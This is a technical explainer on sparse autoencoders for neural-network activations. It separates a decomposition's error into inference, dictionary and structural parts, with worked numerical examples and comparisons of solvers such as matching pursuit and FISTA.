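# Separating dictionary error from inference error in sparse decompositions of neural network activations

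## Sparse decompositions of activations and what they leave over

A sparse decomposition represents a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large fixed collection. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience have used the idea since the 1990s. More recently, it has been applied to the activations of neural networks, especially language models, in the hope that each vector in the collection will match something a person can recognise. The weighted sum almost never equals the original vector. The difference is sometimes small and sometimes a third of the variation in the data, and how to handle it depends on its cause.

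### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes an activation x for each token, which is a vector of d numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, d is 768. Most work on sparse decompositions concerns the residual stream of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The stream is a running total that each block of the network reads and then adds its own output to (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

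The individual numbers in x are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The linear representation hypothesis instead describes the activation in terms of features, which are properties of the input. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that networks should be expected to work this way because most of their arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Computing a feature's strength may still take highly nonlinear computation, as detecting sarcasm might, because the hypothesis only requires the last step, from feature strengths to activation, to be a sum.

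The linear representation hypothesis is partly true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles, and in several other models numbers lie along a spiral. The weak version is so hard to refute that Lee and colleagues question whether it is worth calling a hypothesis.

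The answer also depends on what counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on Othello transcripts. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 62 to 75 percent accurate at distinguishing black from white, but accuracy reached 99 percent for distinguishing "my piece" from "your piece". A sparse decomposition ignores such subtleties and treats every activation as a sum of directions, which is close to the strong version. Anything that does not fit is either left over or takes several atoms to approximate.

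A space of dimension d holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features overlap somewhat. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect, including one trained to pass five features through two dimensions. The trained network represented only the two most important features when features were usually present, but it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when features were absent 90 percent of the time.

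Overlap between feature directions causes errors when features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to mixtures of features even when features do not outnumber neurons.

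A sparse decomposition approximates an activation x as Dz, where D is a matrix called the dictionary and z is a list of weights called the code. The columns of D, called atoms, are n candidate directions, and n is usually much larger than d. The code has one weight per atom, and nearly all of the weights are zero. The atoms with nonzero weight form the code's support, and k is the number of these atoms. Nobody knows D in advance for a real network, so researchers have to estimate both the dictionary and the codes from a large sample of activations.

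### Two ways to compute a code

Classical sparse coding treats the code as the solution of an optimisation problem. With D held fixed, it solves the following for each x separately:

min over z of ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error. The other is the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes weights toward zero. Counting the nonzero weights would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. To learn the dictionary, one alternates between solving for the weights with D fixed and improving D with the weights fixed, keeping every atom at length one. Without that constraint, shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

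This is per-sample inference, a fresh optimisation for every activation, and it gets expensive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They did not solve 40 billion optimisation problems. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which replaces the optimisation with a formula:

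z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The top line is the encoder and the bottom line the decoder. W is an n-by-d matrix, b and c are vectors of offsets, and training adjusts all of them together with D. Each entry of W(x − b) + c is a score for one atom, and σ turns the n scores into a sparse code. Writing u for a score, the common choices of σ are:

- ReLU: max(u, 0).
- TopK: u if it is among the k largest of the n scores, otherwise 0.
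- JumpReLU: u if it exceeds a threshold θ that training sets for each atom, otherwise 0.

ReLU needs a penalty in training to make the codes sparse, usually the same λ‖z‖₁ as above, but the penalty also makes the codes too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single feature whose true strength is 1, with λ = 1. Minimising (1 − z)² + z gives z = 1/2, so the SAE returns half the feature even though z = 1 would reconstruct it exactly. TopK avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and fixing k directly.

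JumpReLU addresses a related problem, which is that an inactive feature often has a small positive score. A ReLU encoder can set that feature's weight to zero by lowering the offset c, but this also lowers the weight when the feature is active. JumpReLU instead applies a threshold, which removes small scores and leaves large ones unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train JumpReLU with a direct penalty on the number of active atoms. The loss on a single activation can jump as the threshold moves, so they estimate how the average loss over many activations changes.

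Whichever σ one picks, a single trained function encodes every input, which is known as amortised inference. Training takes a lot of compute, but computing each code afterwards takes very little. The trade-off is lower accuracy. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) calls the shortfall against the best available code the amortisation gap.

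An SAE encoder can make inference errors because it computes all its scores directly from x and has no later step at which to revise them. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the case for the sprinkler weakens, although the sprinkler's own evidence has not changed. An iterative solver can make this kind of correction because each step starts from what the current code already explains.

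Theory suggests the difference can be large. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for a reader to recover its features when at most k are active. The width must grow roughly in proportion to k if the reader can solve an optimisation problem, but nearly as k² if the reader must use one linear map. Adding an offset and an activation function to the map does not help much.

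Shi and colleagues relay an argument for the weak encoder from the developers of SAEs. If finding a feature takes an elaborate solver, the network's own layers may not be able to use that feature either. The developers left testing this as an open question. Whether or not they are right, a team that means to keep its encoder can still use a per-sample solver to find out where error comes from.

### Residual, L0 and FVU

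The residual is r = x − x̂. Two numbers describe a decomposition over a sample of activations. L0 is the average number of active atoms per activation. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the mean of ‖r‖² divided by the mean squared distance of the activations from their average. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstructions are no better than using the average activation every time.

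As a small example, take d = 3 and the four atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The encoder uses TopK with k = 2, its offsets are zero, and W is the transpose of D, which is how Gao and colleagues initialise W. The sample has two activations. For comparison, the table also gives the best codes with at most two atoms and no negative weights, the same restrictions that apply to the SAE.

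| x | Encoder's code | x̂ from the encoder | ‖r‖² | Best code | ‖r‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 0, 4.8) | (6.88, 0, 3.84) | 9 | (4, 0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 5, −1) | (0, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 1 | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 1 |

The average activation is (2, 2.5, 1), and each activation lies at squared distance 14.25 from it. L0 is 1.5 for both the encoder's codes and the best codes, since each set has one code with two active atoms and another with one. The encoder's codes leave a mean squared residual of 5, so FVU is 5/14.25, or 0.35. The best codes use the same dictionary but reduce the mean squared residual to 0.5 and FVU to 0.035, a tenth of the encoder's error.

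The encoder overshoots on (4, 0, 3). This vector points nearly along the slanted atom, which gets the highest score, 4.8. The encoder also gives (1, 0, 0) its full score of 4, as if the slanted atom were not there. Training would move W away from this starting point and might well fix a case this small.

The support can rebuild the activation exactly, with weights of 1.75 on (1, 0, 0) and 3.75 on the slanted atom. Weights of 4 and 3 on the perpendicular pair also rebuild it exactly. Since neither code leaves a residual, the residual can't be used to tell which of them, if either, matches the features that produced x.

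The error on (0, 5, −1) has a different cause. No atom has a negative third coordinate, so no nonnegative code can produce one. A fifth atom along (0, 5, −1) would fix that. In principle, adding enough atoms can eliminate the error on any number of activations. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one atom per activation, but we would learn nothing from it. An FVU therefore means little without the L0 and the dictionary size.

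### Choosing a remedy

In practice, dictionaries leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explain at least 65 percent of the variance, so the FVU could be as high as 0.35. Reconstruction error also worsens the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions from their 16-million-atom dictionary into GPT-4, its language-modelling loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

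A team with a residual like that can train a wider dictionary, but this can take a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues report that one openly released suite of more than 400 dictionaries took over 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. The team can also keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a per-sample solver, an arrangement that O'Neill and colleagues call SAE with inference-time optimisation. This needs no new training but takes more compute at each use. A third option is to change the model of activations, for instance by allowing components that are curved or that are present on nearly every input.

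Choosing the wrong fix can increase the error. In the small example, better codes remove nine tenths of the squared error, and adding the fifth atom then removes the rest. But if the fifth atom is added first, with W still set to the transpose of D, both it and (0, 1, 0) score about 5 on (0, 5, −1). The encoder then counts the activation twice, and FVU rises from 0.35 to 1.19, which is worse than predicting the mean. This encoder is contrived, but dictionary and inference errors are entangled in general. As Vafaii and colleagues stress, the dictionary limits which codes are available, and during training the codes determine how the dictionary changes. They also cite a controlled experiment in which, unlike in the example, better inference was not enough. Iterative inference on an SAE's learned dictionary failed to close the gap in recovering the true features.

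A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.35 could reflect any of three kinds of error. In inference error, the code is worse than the dictionary allows. In dictionary error, the dictionary lacks atoms it needs or has atoms that point in the wrong direction. In structural error, the activations contain structure that no dictionary of that size could reproduce with so few active atoms.

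## Three sources of error, defined by what would remove them

Inference, dictionary and structural error share a unit, the mean squared residual. Each is the amount by which that residual would fall after one particular improvement. To define them, take activations x from some distribution, such as one layer of a model reading ordinary web text, with the offset b already subtracted. An encoder gives each x a code ẑ with at most k active atoms. The definitions use three averages:

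- E_obs is the mean of ‖x − Dẑ‖², the squared residual that the encoder actually leaves.
- E(D) is the mean squared residual if every activation had its best code, meaning the code with at most k active atoms that minimises ‖x − Dz‖².
- E* is the lowest value of E that any dictionary with n atoms can reach.

The errors are the steps down from E_obs to zero:

inference error = E_obs − E(D)

dictionary error = E(D) − E*

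structural error = E*

The three terms add up to E_obs because E(D) and E* cancel. None of them can be negative, because the encoder's code is one of the candidates for best code, D is one of the candidates for best dictionary, and E* is an average of squares. Dividing all three by the variance of the activations splits the FVU in the same proportions.

The guarantee on inference error requires the SAE's codes and the best codes to follow the same constraints. If an SAE limits only the average number of active atoms, as JumpReLU does, an activation coded with ten atoms may have a smaller residual than its best five-atom code. The best codes must then have the same average limit, with atoms distributed across activations to minimize the total error. They must also follow the same rule about negative weights.

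Nobody can compute E(D) exactly for a realistic dictionary. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, note that finding the best k-sparse code is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Even choosing three atoms from 4,096 gives 11 billion possible supports. A practical solver finds a good code but may miss the best one, so its residual is an upper limit on E(D), and the inference error calculated from that residual is a lower limit on the true inference error.

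The choice of solver matters because any inference error the solver fails to remove looks like dictionary or structural error. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three solvers with the trained encoder on frozen dictionaries of 4,096 atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and refits the weights, cut the relative reconstruction error by 15 to 25 percent. It also handled activations that are not exactly k-sparse better than the other two solvers did.

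### Wrong weights and wrong support

An encoder can choose the wrong atoms, or it can choose good atoms and give them the wrong weights. Let p be the orthogonal projection of x onto the span of the atoms the encoder chose. This is the closest point to x that any weights on those atoms can reach. The remainder x − p is perpendicular to every chosen atom, so by Pythagoras's theorem

‖x − Dẑ‖² = ‖p − Dẑ‖² + ‖x − p‖²

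The term ‖p − Dẑ‖² is the weight error, and a least-squares refit on the same support removes it. The support error is ‖x − p‖² minus the squared residual of the best code, and removing it requires different atoms. It cannot be negative, because p uses at most k atoms. If weights must be nonnegative, as in most SAEs, p becomes the closest point to x that nonnegative weights can reach, and the weight error is the drop in squared residual from refitting.

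Shrinkage is pure weight error. If an SAE reconstructs a feature of strength 1 at half strength, it leaves a squared residual of 0.25, and refitting the weights removes all of it. In the small example above, the squared residual of 9 on (4, 0, 3) is also all weight error, because the encoder's support can rebuild that activation exactly.

A perfect dictionary does not prevent this. Vafaii and colleagues write out what happens when an encoder scores each atom by projecting x onto it, with the true dictionary in place:

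score of atom i = zᵢ + Σ (overlap of atoms i and j) × zⱼ, summed over the other atoms j

The slanted atom (0.6, 0, 0.8) gets its score of 4.8 on (4, 0, 3) from overlap. If the true code puts 4 on the first axis and 3 on the third, the slanted atom's own weight is 0 and the whole score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3. Overlap can cause error even when only one feature is active. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives this error for an SAE whose weights match the true features. The SAE returns the feature plus every other atom that its σ lets through, each weighted in proportion to its overlap with the feature. In the example, an activation equal to the slanted atom gets scores of 1 for that atom and 0.8 for the third axis. TopK with k = 2 keeps both, and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0, 1.6). The squared residual of 0.64 is again all weight error.

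### The four parts in one activation

Suppose x = (3, 4, 1), the only atoms are coordinate axes 1 and 2, and k = 1. The encoder chooses axis 1 and gives it a weight of 2. The table shows the reconstruction improving one step at a time.

| Reconstruction | x minus reconstruction | Squared residual | Drop | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: 2 on axis 1 | (1, 4, 1) | 18 | | |
| Refit: 3 on axis 1 | (0, 4, 1) | 17 | 1 | weight |
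| Best code: 4 on axis 2 | (3, 0, 1) | 10 | 7 | support |
| New atom: 5 on (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 9 | dictionary |

Inference error accounts for 8 of the 18, and most of it comes from the choice of atom. The new atom replaces an old one, so n is still 2. A squared residual of 1 remains.

An atom along (3, 4, 1) would remove the remaining error of 1, and an atom along any other single activation would likewise remove all of that activation's error. Vainsencher and colleagues warn, however, that a dictionary made of the sample itself will probably do badly on new data. Structural error is therefore defined only as an average over a distribution of activations, for a stated n and k.

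Suppose, then, that the activations (3, 4, 1), (3, 4, −1), (4, −3, 1) and (4, −3, −1) are equally likely. With two atoms and k = 1, the best dictionary is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), which leaves a squared residual of 1 on every activation. The two axes leave 10 on every activation, even with the best codes. Over this distribution the dictionary error really is 9 and the structural error really is 1. Other values of n and k give other answers:

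| n | k | Structural error | One of the best dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | the same |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | atoms along (3, 4, 1), (3, 4, −1) and (4, −3, 0) |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | atoms along (3, 4, −1), (4, −3, −1) and (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | one atom along each activation |

Raising k from 1 to 2 does not reduce the error with two atoms, but it removes all the remaining error with three. When n equals k, every code can use the whole dictionary, so the only choice is which k-dimensional subspace the atoms span. Principal component analysis solves that problem exactly. For larger n, Vainsencher and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds the optimal dictionary, even for a given finite sample. The best dictionary trained so far gives only an upper bound on E*, so its residual may still contain dictionary error.

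The earlier example with four atoms and two activations shows why n has to stay fixed. Adding a fifth atom removed the error of 0.5 that remained with the best codes, but four atoms would have been enough if one had pointed along each activation. The 0.5 is therefore all dictionary error, and the structural error at n = 4 is zero.

Dictionary error can be negative on a single activation, although its average cannot. Suppose (0, 5, 0) also occurs, but so rarely that the best two-atom dictionary barely changes. The axes reconstruct this activation perfectly, while the best dictionary leaves a squared residual of about 9, so the dictionary error is negative. This happens because the best dictionary minimizes average error, which depends mostly on the common activations. A list of the tokens with the largest dictionary error therefore depends on which inputs the best dictionary reconstructs well.

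### Too little data, or a poor optimum

A dictionary can fall short of the best one for several reasons, and statistical learning theory has a standard way to separate them. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a trained model into three successive differences:

- Approximation error: the best model in the chosen family is worse than the best model of any kind.
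- Estimation error: the model that fits the training sample best is worse, on new data, than the best in the family.
- Optimisation error: training stops at a model other than the one that fits the sample best.

If the family is all dictionaries with n atoms, with the best codes supplied, approximation error corresponds to structural error. Dictionary error is the sum of the other two. Write Dₘ for the dictionary that leaves the least error on m training activations, again with the best codes. Then

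E(D) − E* = [E(Dₘ) − E*] + [E(D) − E(Dₘ)]

The left-hand bracket is estimation error, which cannot be negative. The other bracket is optimisation error, which can be negative because training may stop at a dictionary that fits the sample slightly worse than Dₘ but does better on new activations.

More data shrinks estimation error, but the guarantees are weak at the sizes in use. Vainsencher and colleagues prove that the average error on new activations exceeds the average on the sample by at most roughly √(dn log(mk)/m), for activations of length one and dictionaries whose atoms do not overlap much. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (2013) proves a two-sided bound that covers many other penalties and constraints. If a bound η holds in both directions for every dictionary at once, estimation error is at most 2η, because the sample average can be too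 low by η for Dₘ and too high by η for the best dictionary. For example, suppose d = 512, n = 4,096 and k = 32, and the overlaps of any atom with any 31 others sum to at most a half. With a billion activations, the k-sparse bound of Vainsencher and colleagues still allows a gap of 0.13, when the error cannot exceed 1. Actual gaps may be far smaller, since the bound has to cover the worst case.

Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, ran an experiment in which both kinds of shortfall appear. They generated noiseless data in 50 dimensions from a true dictionary of 70 atoms, with three active at a time, so structural error at n = 70 and k = 3 is zero. They then trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms on 300 samples. The trained 70-atom dictionary left error even on its own training data, although a dictionary with zero error existed.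 They suggest that such algorithms get stuck in local minima. Adding atoms lowered the error on both training and test data up to a point. Beyond that point, larger dictionaries fitted the training data perfectly but did worse on the test data, which is estimation error. The largest dictionaries had more atoms than there were training samples, so they could memorise the training set.

SAEs also get stuck in local minima. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 11 features active on average. All runs ended at the correct L0 of 11, but SAEs learned the true features when L0 was lowered from 20 and kept many wrong atoms when it was raised from 2. Since the data and final L0 were the same, the difference came from the starting L0.

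Bottou and Bousquet also distinguish between problems limited by data and problems limited by computing time. When time is the limit, rough optimisation over many examples can work better than careful optimisation over few. SAE training is usually limited by time, since a language model can produce almost as many activations as needed.

An SAE has one more source of dictionary error. Its training loss depends on the codes its encoder produces, whereas E(D) assumes the best codes. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training would therefore find the dictionary that works best with that encoder, which may not be the one with the lowest E(D).

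### The precedent in variational autoencoders

Work on variational autoencoders (VAEs) has measured how far a decoder adapts to its encoder. A VAE is a generative model whose encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) call the difference between the log-probability and this bound the inference gap, and split it in two. The approximation gap is the difference that remains with the best distribution of the permitted type, found by a separate optimisation for each data point. The amortisation gap is the further difference from using the encoder's distribution instead.

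The amortisation gap corresponds to inference error. The approximation gap comes from allowing only simple distributions, such as those that treat the coordinates of the code as independent. Its nearest equivalent in an SAE is a restriction on the codes, such as not allowing negative weights. Neither gap resembles dictionary or structural error, because both are defined for a fixed decoder.

With the simple distributions, Cremer and colleagues found approximation and amortisation gaps of 1.43 and 1.34 nats (units of log-probability) on images of handwritten digits. The gaps were 3.06 and 4.22 on images of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on small colour photographs. The encoder's share of the total gap grew as the data became harder. When they replaced a trained encoder with a purely linear one fitted to the same decoder, amortisation made up 43.2 of the 45.1 nats. An SAE encoder is a linear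 map followed by a simple σ, so this is the closest of their cases to an SAE, though the models differ too much for the numbers to apply to SAEs.

The approximation gaps were small partly because the decoders had adapted. On the digits, restricting inference to the best simple distribution lost 1.43 nats for a decoder trained with simple distributions and 24.6 nats for one trained with more flexible distributions. If SAE dictionaries adapt to their encoders in a similar way, E_obs − E(D) understates the error a weak encoder causes, because some of that error has moved into the dictionary. The gain from swapping one component can then also depend on which was swapped first. The encoders in these experiments overfitted more than the decoders, which is a reason to measure inference error on activations the SAE did not train on.

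Some work on SAEs defines the amortisation gap with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed k. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) add the penalty to the squared residual of the encoder's code, then subtract the lowest total that any code achieves. This gap cannot be negative either, but it differs from inference error at fixed k. In the shrinkage example, with a feature of strength 1 and a penalty of |z|, the halved weight gives the lowest total, 0.75. An encoder that returns the correct value of 1 has a total of 1, so its amortisation gap is 0.25, even though it leaves no residual and its inference error with k fixed at 1 is zero.

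### Reconstruction error and recovery error

These definitions all concern reconstruction, meaning how close Dz comes to x. Interpretability researchers also care about recovery, meaning whether the atoms and codes match the features the network uses. A dictionary with no dictionary error may still have atoms that don't match those features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, again with 11 active on average. They built an SAE from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 reached 2.73 with atoms that mixed several features. When atoms are perpendicular, keeping the largest scores gives the best code, so the SAE built from the true features has no inference error. Since the trained SAE's dictionary reaches 2.73, E* is at most 2.73, and the true dictionary has a dictionary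 error of at least 4.88 − 2.73 = 2.15.

A two-feature example adapted from their proof shows where the advantage comes from. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular and of length one. The activation is f₁ with probability 0.4, f₁ + f₂ with probability 0.4, and zero otherwise. With one active atom, the true dictionary loses f₂ whenever both features are present, so its mean squared residual is 0.4. If we replace f₂ with an atom halfway between f₁ and f₂, the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, so it is better by the definitions above. With two active atoms, both dictionaries have zero residual.

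An SAE benefits from such mixtures when features are correlated. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows in a simplified model that forcing each atom to represent one feature increases both the reconstruction error and the number of atoms in use. How much the best SAE mixes features depends especially on how often they occur together.

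When features are independent and k is correct, good recovery of the dictionary guarantees a low E(D). Sulam and colleagues measure the distance between a learned and a true dictionary as the average squared distance from each true atom to the nearest learned one, ignoring sign. They prove that E(D) is at most k times this distance for noiseless data whose weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The bound holds because one can move each true weight to the nearest learned atom, and the resulting errors add up without cross terms. To prove the converse, they also need a low residual with only one active atom and little overlap between atoms.

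Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish between identifying the dictionary from data and identifying the code when the dictionary is known. For the code to be unique, no set of 2k or fewer atoms may be linearly dependent. The dictionary in the small example fails this test with k = 2 because three of its four atoms lie in a plane, so (4, 0, 3) has two exact codes. A solver that penalises the sum of absolute weights picks the code with the slanted atom, whichever code is true, because its weights total 5.5 rather than 7. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries with unique codes.

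Recovery therefore needs its own measurements. O'Neill and colleagues use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with a learned one and averages the absolute correlations. They compute it separately for the codes and the atoms. The guarantees of the residual split do not apply to differences in MCC between methods. A solver that minimises the residual can replace a correct code with an incorrect one, so inference that improves reconstruction can lower the MCC.

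On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that iterative inference on an SAE's dictionary did not meaningfully improve MCC, and they concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a similar change reduced reconstruction error. These results are compatible because better codes on atoms that point in the wrong directions can bring Dz closer to x without bringing z closer to the true features.

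## Inference error: how far an encoder falls short of the best sparse code

A standard SAE encoder cannot find the best code for every activation, however much it is trained. O'Neill and colleagues proved this for encoders that apply one linear map and then a fixed nonlinearity. Their theorem covers activations x = Dz, where D has more atoms than dimensions (n > d) and z may be any code with at most k active atoms, for some k of at least 2. D also has the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so an ideal solver can recover z exactly from x. The encoder still gets some codes wrong, so its amortisation gap is above zero.

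### Why one linear map is not enough

The proof uses n codes, each with a single active atom at strength 1. The encoder's n scores for each code form one row of an n-by-n matrix. The scores are linear in x, and x has only d coordinates, so the matrix has rank at most d.

For a ReLU encoder to get all n codes right, every diagonal entry must be 1 and every other entry must be zero or negative. A matrix of low rank can meet both conditions. For example, the introduction's three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, give a matrix of rank 2 with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else.

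The encoder cannot be correct on every activation with two active atoms. Because scores are linear, when atoms i and j are both active, atom i's score is 1 plus atom j's contribution. The correct weight is still 1, so that contribution must be zero. Applying this to every pair makes all the off-diagonal entries zero and leaves the identity matrix, which has rank n. But the rank cannot exceed d, which is less than n. Offsets do not help, because an encoder that is correct at every strength needs offsets of zero.

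Suppose two of the three features in the plane are active at strength 1. Each of them scores 1/2 and the third scores −1, so the encoder returns both active features at half strength and leaves a squared residual of 1/4. Only one nonnegative code with at most two atoms reconstructs this activation exactly, and a solver can find it. A different W could also encode this activation correctly, but it would then get another one wrong.

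The same reasoning covers TopK and JumpReLU, since both leave the scores they keep unchanged. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit for noisy data in which each feature is either on or off. If an atom partly overlaps another, no function of a single score equals, for every x, the probability that the atom's feature is on. That probability rises fastest in a direction that depends on x, whereas each score varies with x along one fixed direction. Their result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and the common gated SAEs, but not to TopK, because whether TopK keeps an atom depends on all the other scores.

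### A worst-case claim

The theorem holds if even one code is wrong, so it doesn't establish how large the average error is. Suppose that in the plane example 99 percent of activations contain one feature and 1 percent contain two, with all features equally common. The mean squared residual is then 0.0025 and the variance is 1, so the FVU is 0.25 percent. The theorem still holds, but an error this small would not justify replacing the encoder.

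The same distinction explains why the theorem does not contradict earlier proofs that one-layer autoencoders can recover sparse codes, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Those proofs are local, meaning that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. They also assume that the codes are drawn at random from a stated distribution, and they show that the encoder finds the right support with high probability, so it can still fail on unlikely codes. Many of them also allow the weights to be approximate. The theorem does not cover encoders that refine their code over several steps or layers.

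The theorem also concerns codes rather than residuals. An encoder that uses more than k atoms can return the wrong code and still reconstruct x exactly. But if it uses at most k atoms and k-sparse codes are unique, every wrong code leaves a residual. The theorem then guarantees some inference error, though measuring how much requires a solver.

### How the solvers work

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It starts with all weights at zero and the residual r equal to x, then repeats three operations:

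1. Compute the overlap of every atom with r, which is the list Dᵀr.
2. Choose the atom with the largest overlap.
3. Add that overlap to the atom's weight, and subtract the atom times the overlap from r.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that after each round the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen and never gets longer. But the residual may not stay perpendicular to atoms chosen earlier, so their weights can become suboptimal.

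Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting all the chosen weights with least squares after every choice, so its codes have no weight error. The refit requires solving a separate small system of equations for each activation, which is poorly suited to graphics processors.

Gradient pursuit approximates the refit with a single step. The squared residual falls fastest when the weights of the chosen atoms change in proportion to their overlaps with r, which the solver has already computed to choose an atom. Let v be the vector of these overlaps, with zeros for the atoms not chosen, and let c = Dv be the change in the reconstruction per unit step. The best step length is (r·c)/(c·c). To keep weights nonnegative, the solver picks the atom with the largest positive overlap and sets any weight that turns negative to zero.

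FISTA tackles the penalised problem from the introduction, ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and adjusts all the weights together. It speeds up a simpler method, ISTA, whose step for nonnegative weights is

z ← max(z + αDᵀ(x − Dz) − αλ/2, 0)

where α is a step size no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Starting from z = 0, the opening step gives max(αDᵀx − αλ/2, 0). That is a ReLU encoder with W = αDᵀ and all offsets equal to −αλ/2. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes the same comparison with trained weights: a ReLU encoder resembles a learned version of ISTA without the refinement, and a TopK encoder resembles one step of a related method that keeps only the largest weights. What the encoder lacks is the later steps, where −αDᵀDz lowers an atom's weight if other atoms already account for its evidence.

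FISTA adds momentum by taking each step from a point a little beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, the worst-case gap between the objective and its minimum is proportional to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA.

The activation (4, 0, 3) from the small example shows the differences. The dictionary consists of the three coordinate axes and the slanted atom (0.6, 0, 0.8), and k is 2.

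| Method | Weight on (1, 0, 0) | Weight on the slanted atom | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK encoder | 4 | 4.8 | 9 |
| Matching pursuit | 1.12 | 4.8 | 0.71 |
| Gradient pursuit | 1.12 | 4.8 | 0.71 |
| Gradient pursuit, one extra step | 1.12 | 4.13 | 0.25 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| FISTA with λ = 0.4, run to convergence | 1.625 | 3.625 | 0.05 |

All the methods use the same two atoms, so they differ only in weight error. Matching pursuit leaves the slanted atom at 4.8, its weight from the first round. Gradient pursuit also leaves it at 4.8 until it takes another step, because the residual is perpendicular to the slanted atom when it adds the axis atom. FISTA's weights are nearly right, but the penalty lowers each by 0.125.

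### Bounding the error from above

These solvers can also choose the wrong atoms. If we replace the slanted atom with (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and take x = (3, 3, 0), again with k = 2 and nonnegative weights, then a weight of 3 on each of the first two axes reconstructs x exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit instead chooses the new atom first, because that atom has the largest overlap with x (4), and it never drops an atom once chosen. It ends with a squared residual of 1.8. A TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ leaves a squared residual of 9, so comparing it with the solver gives an inference error of 7.2, while the true value is 9.

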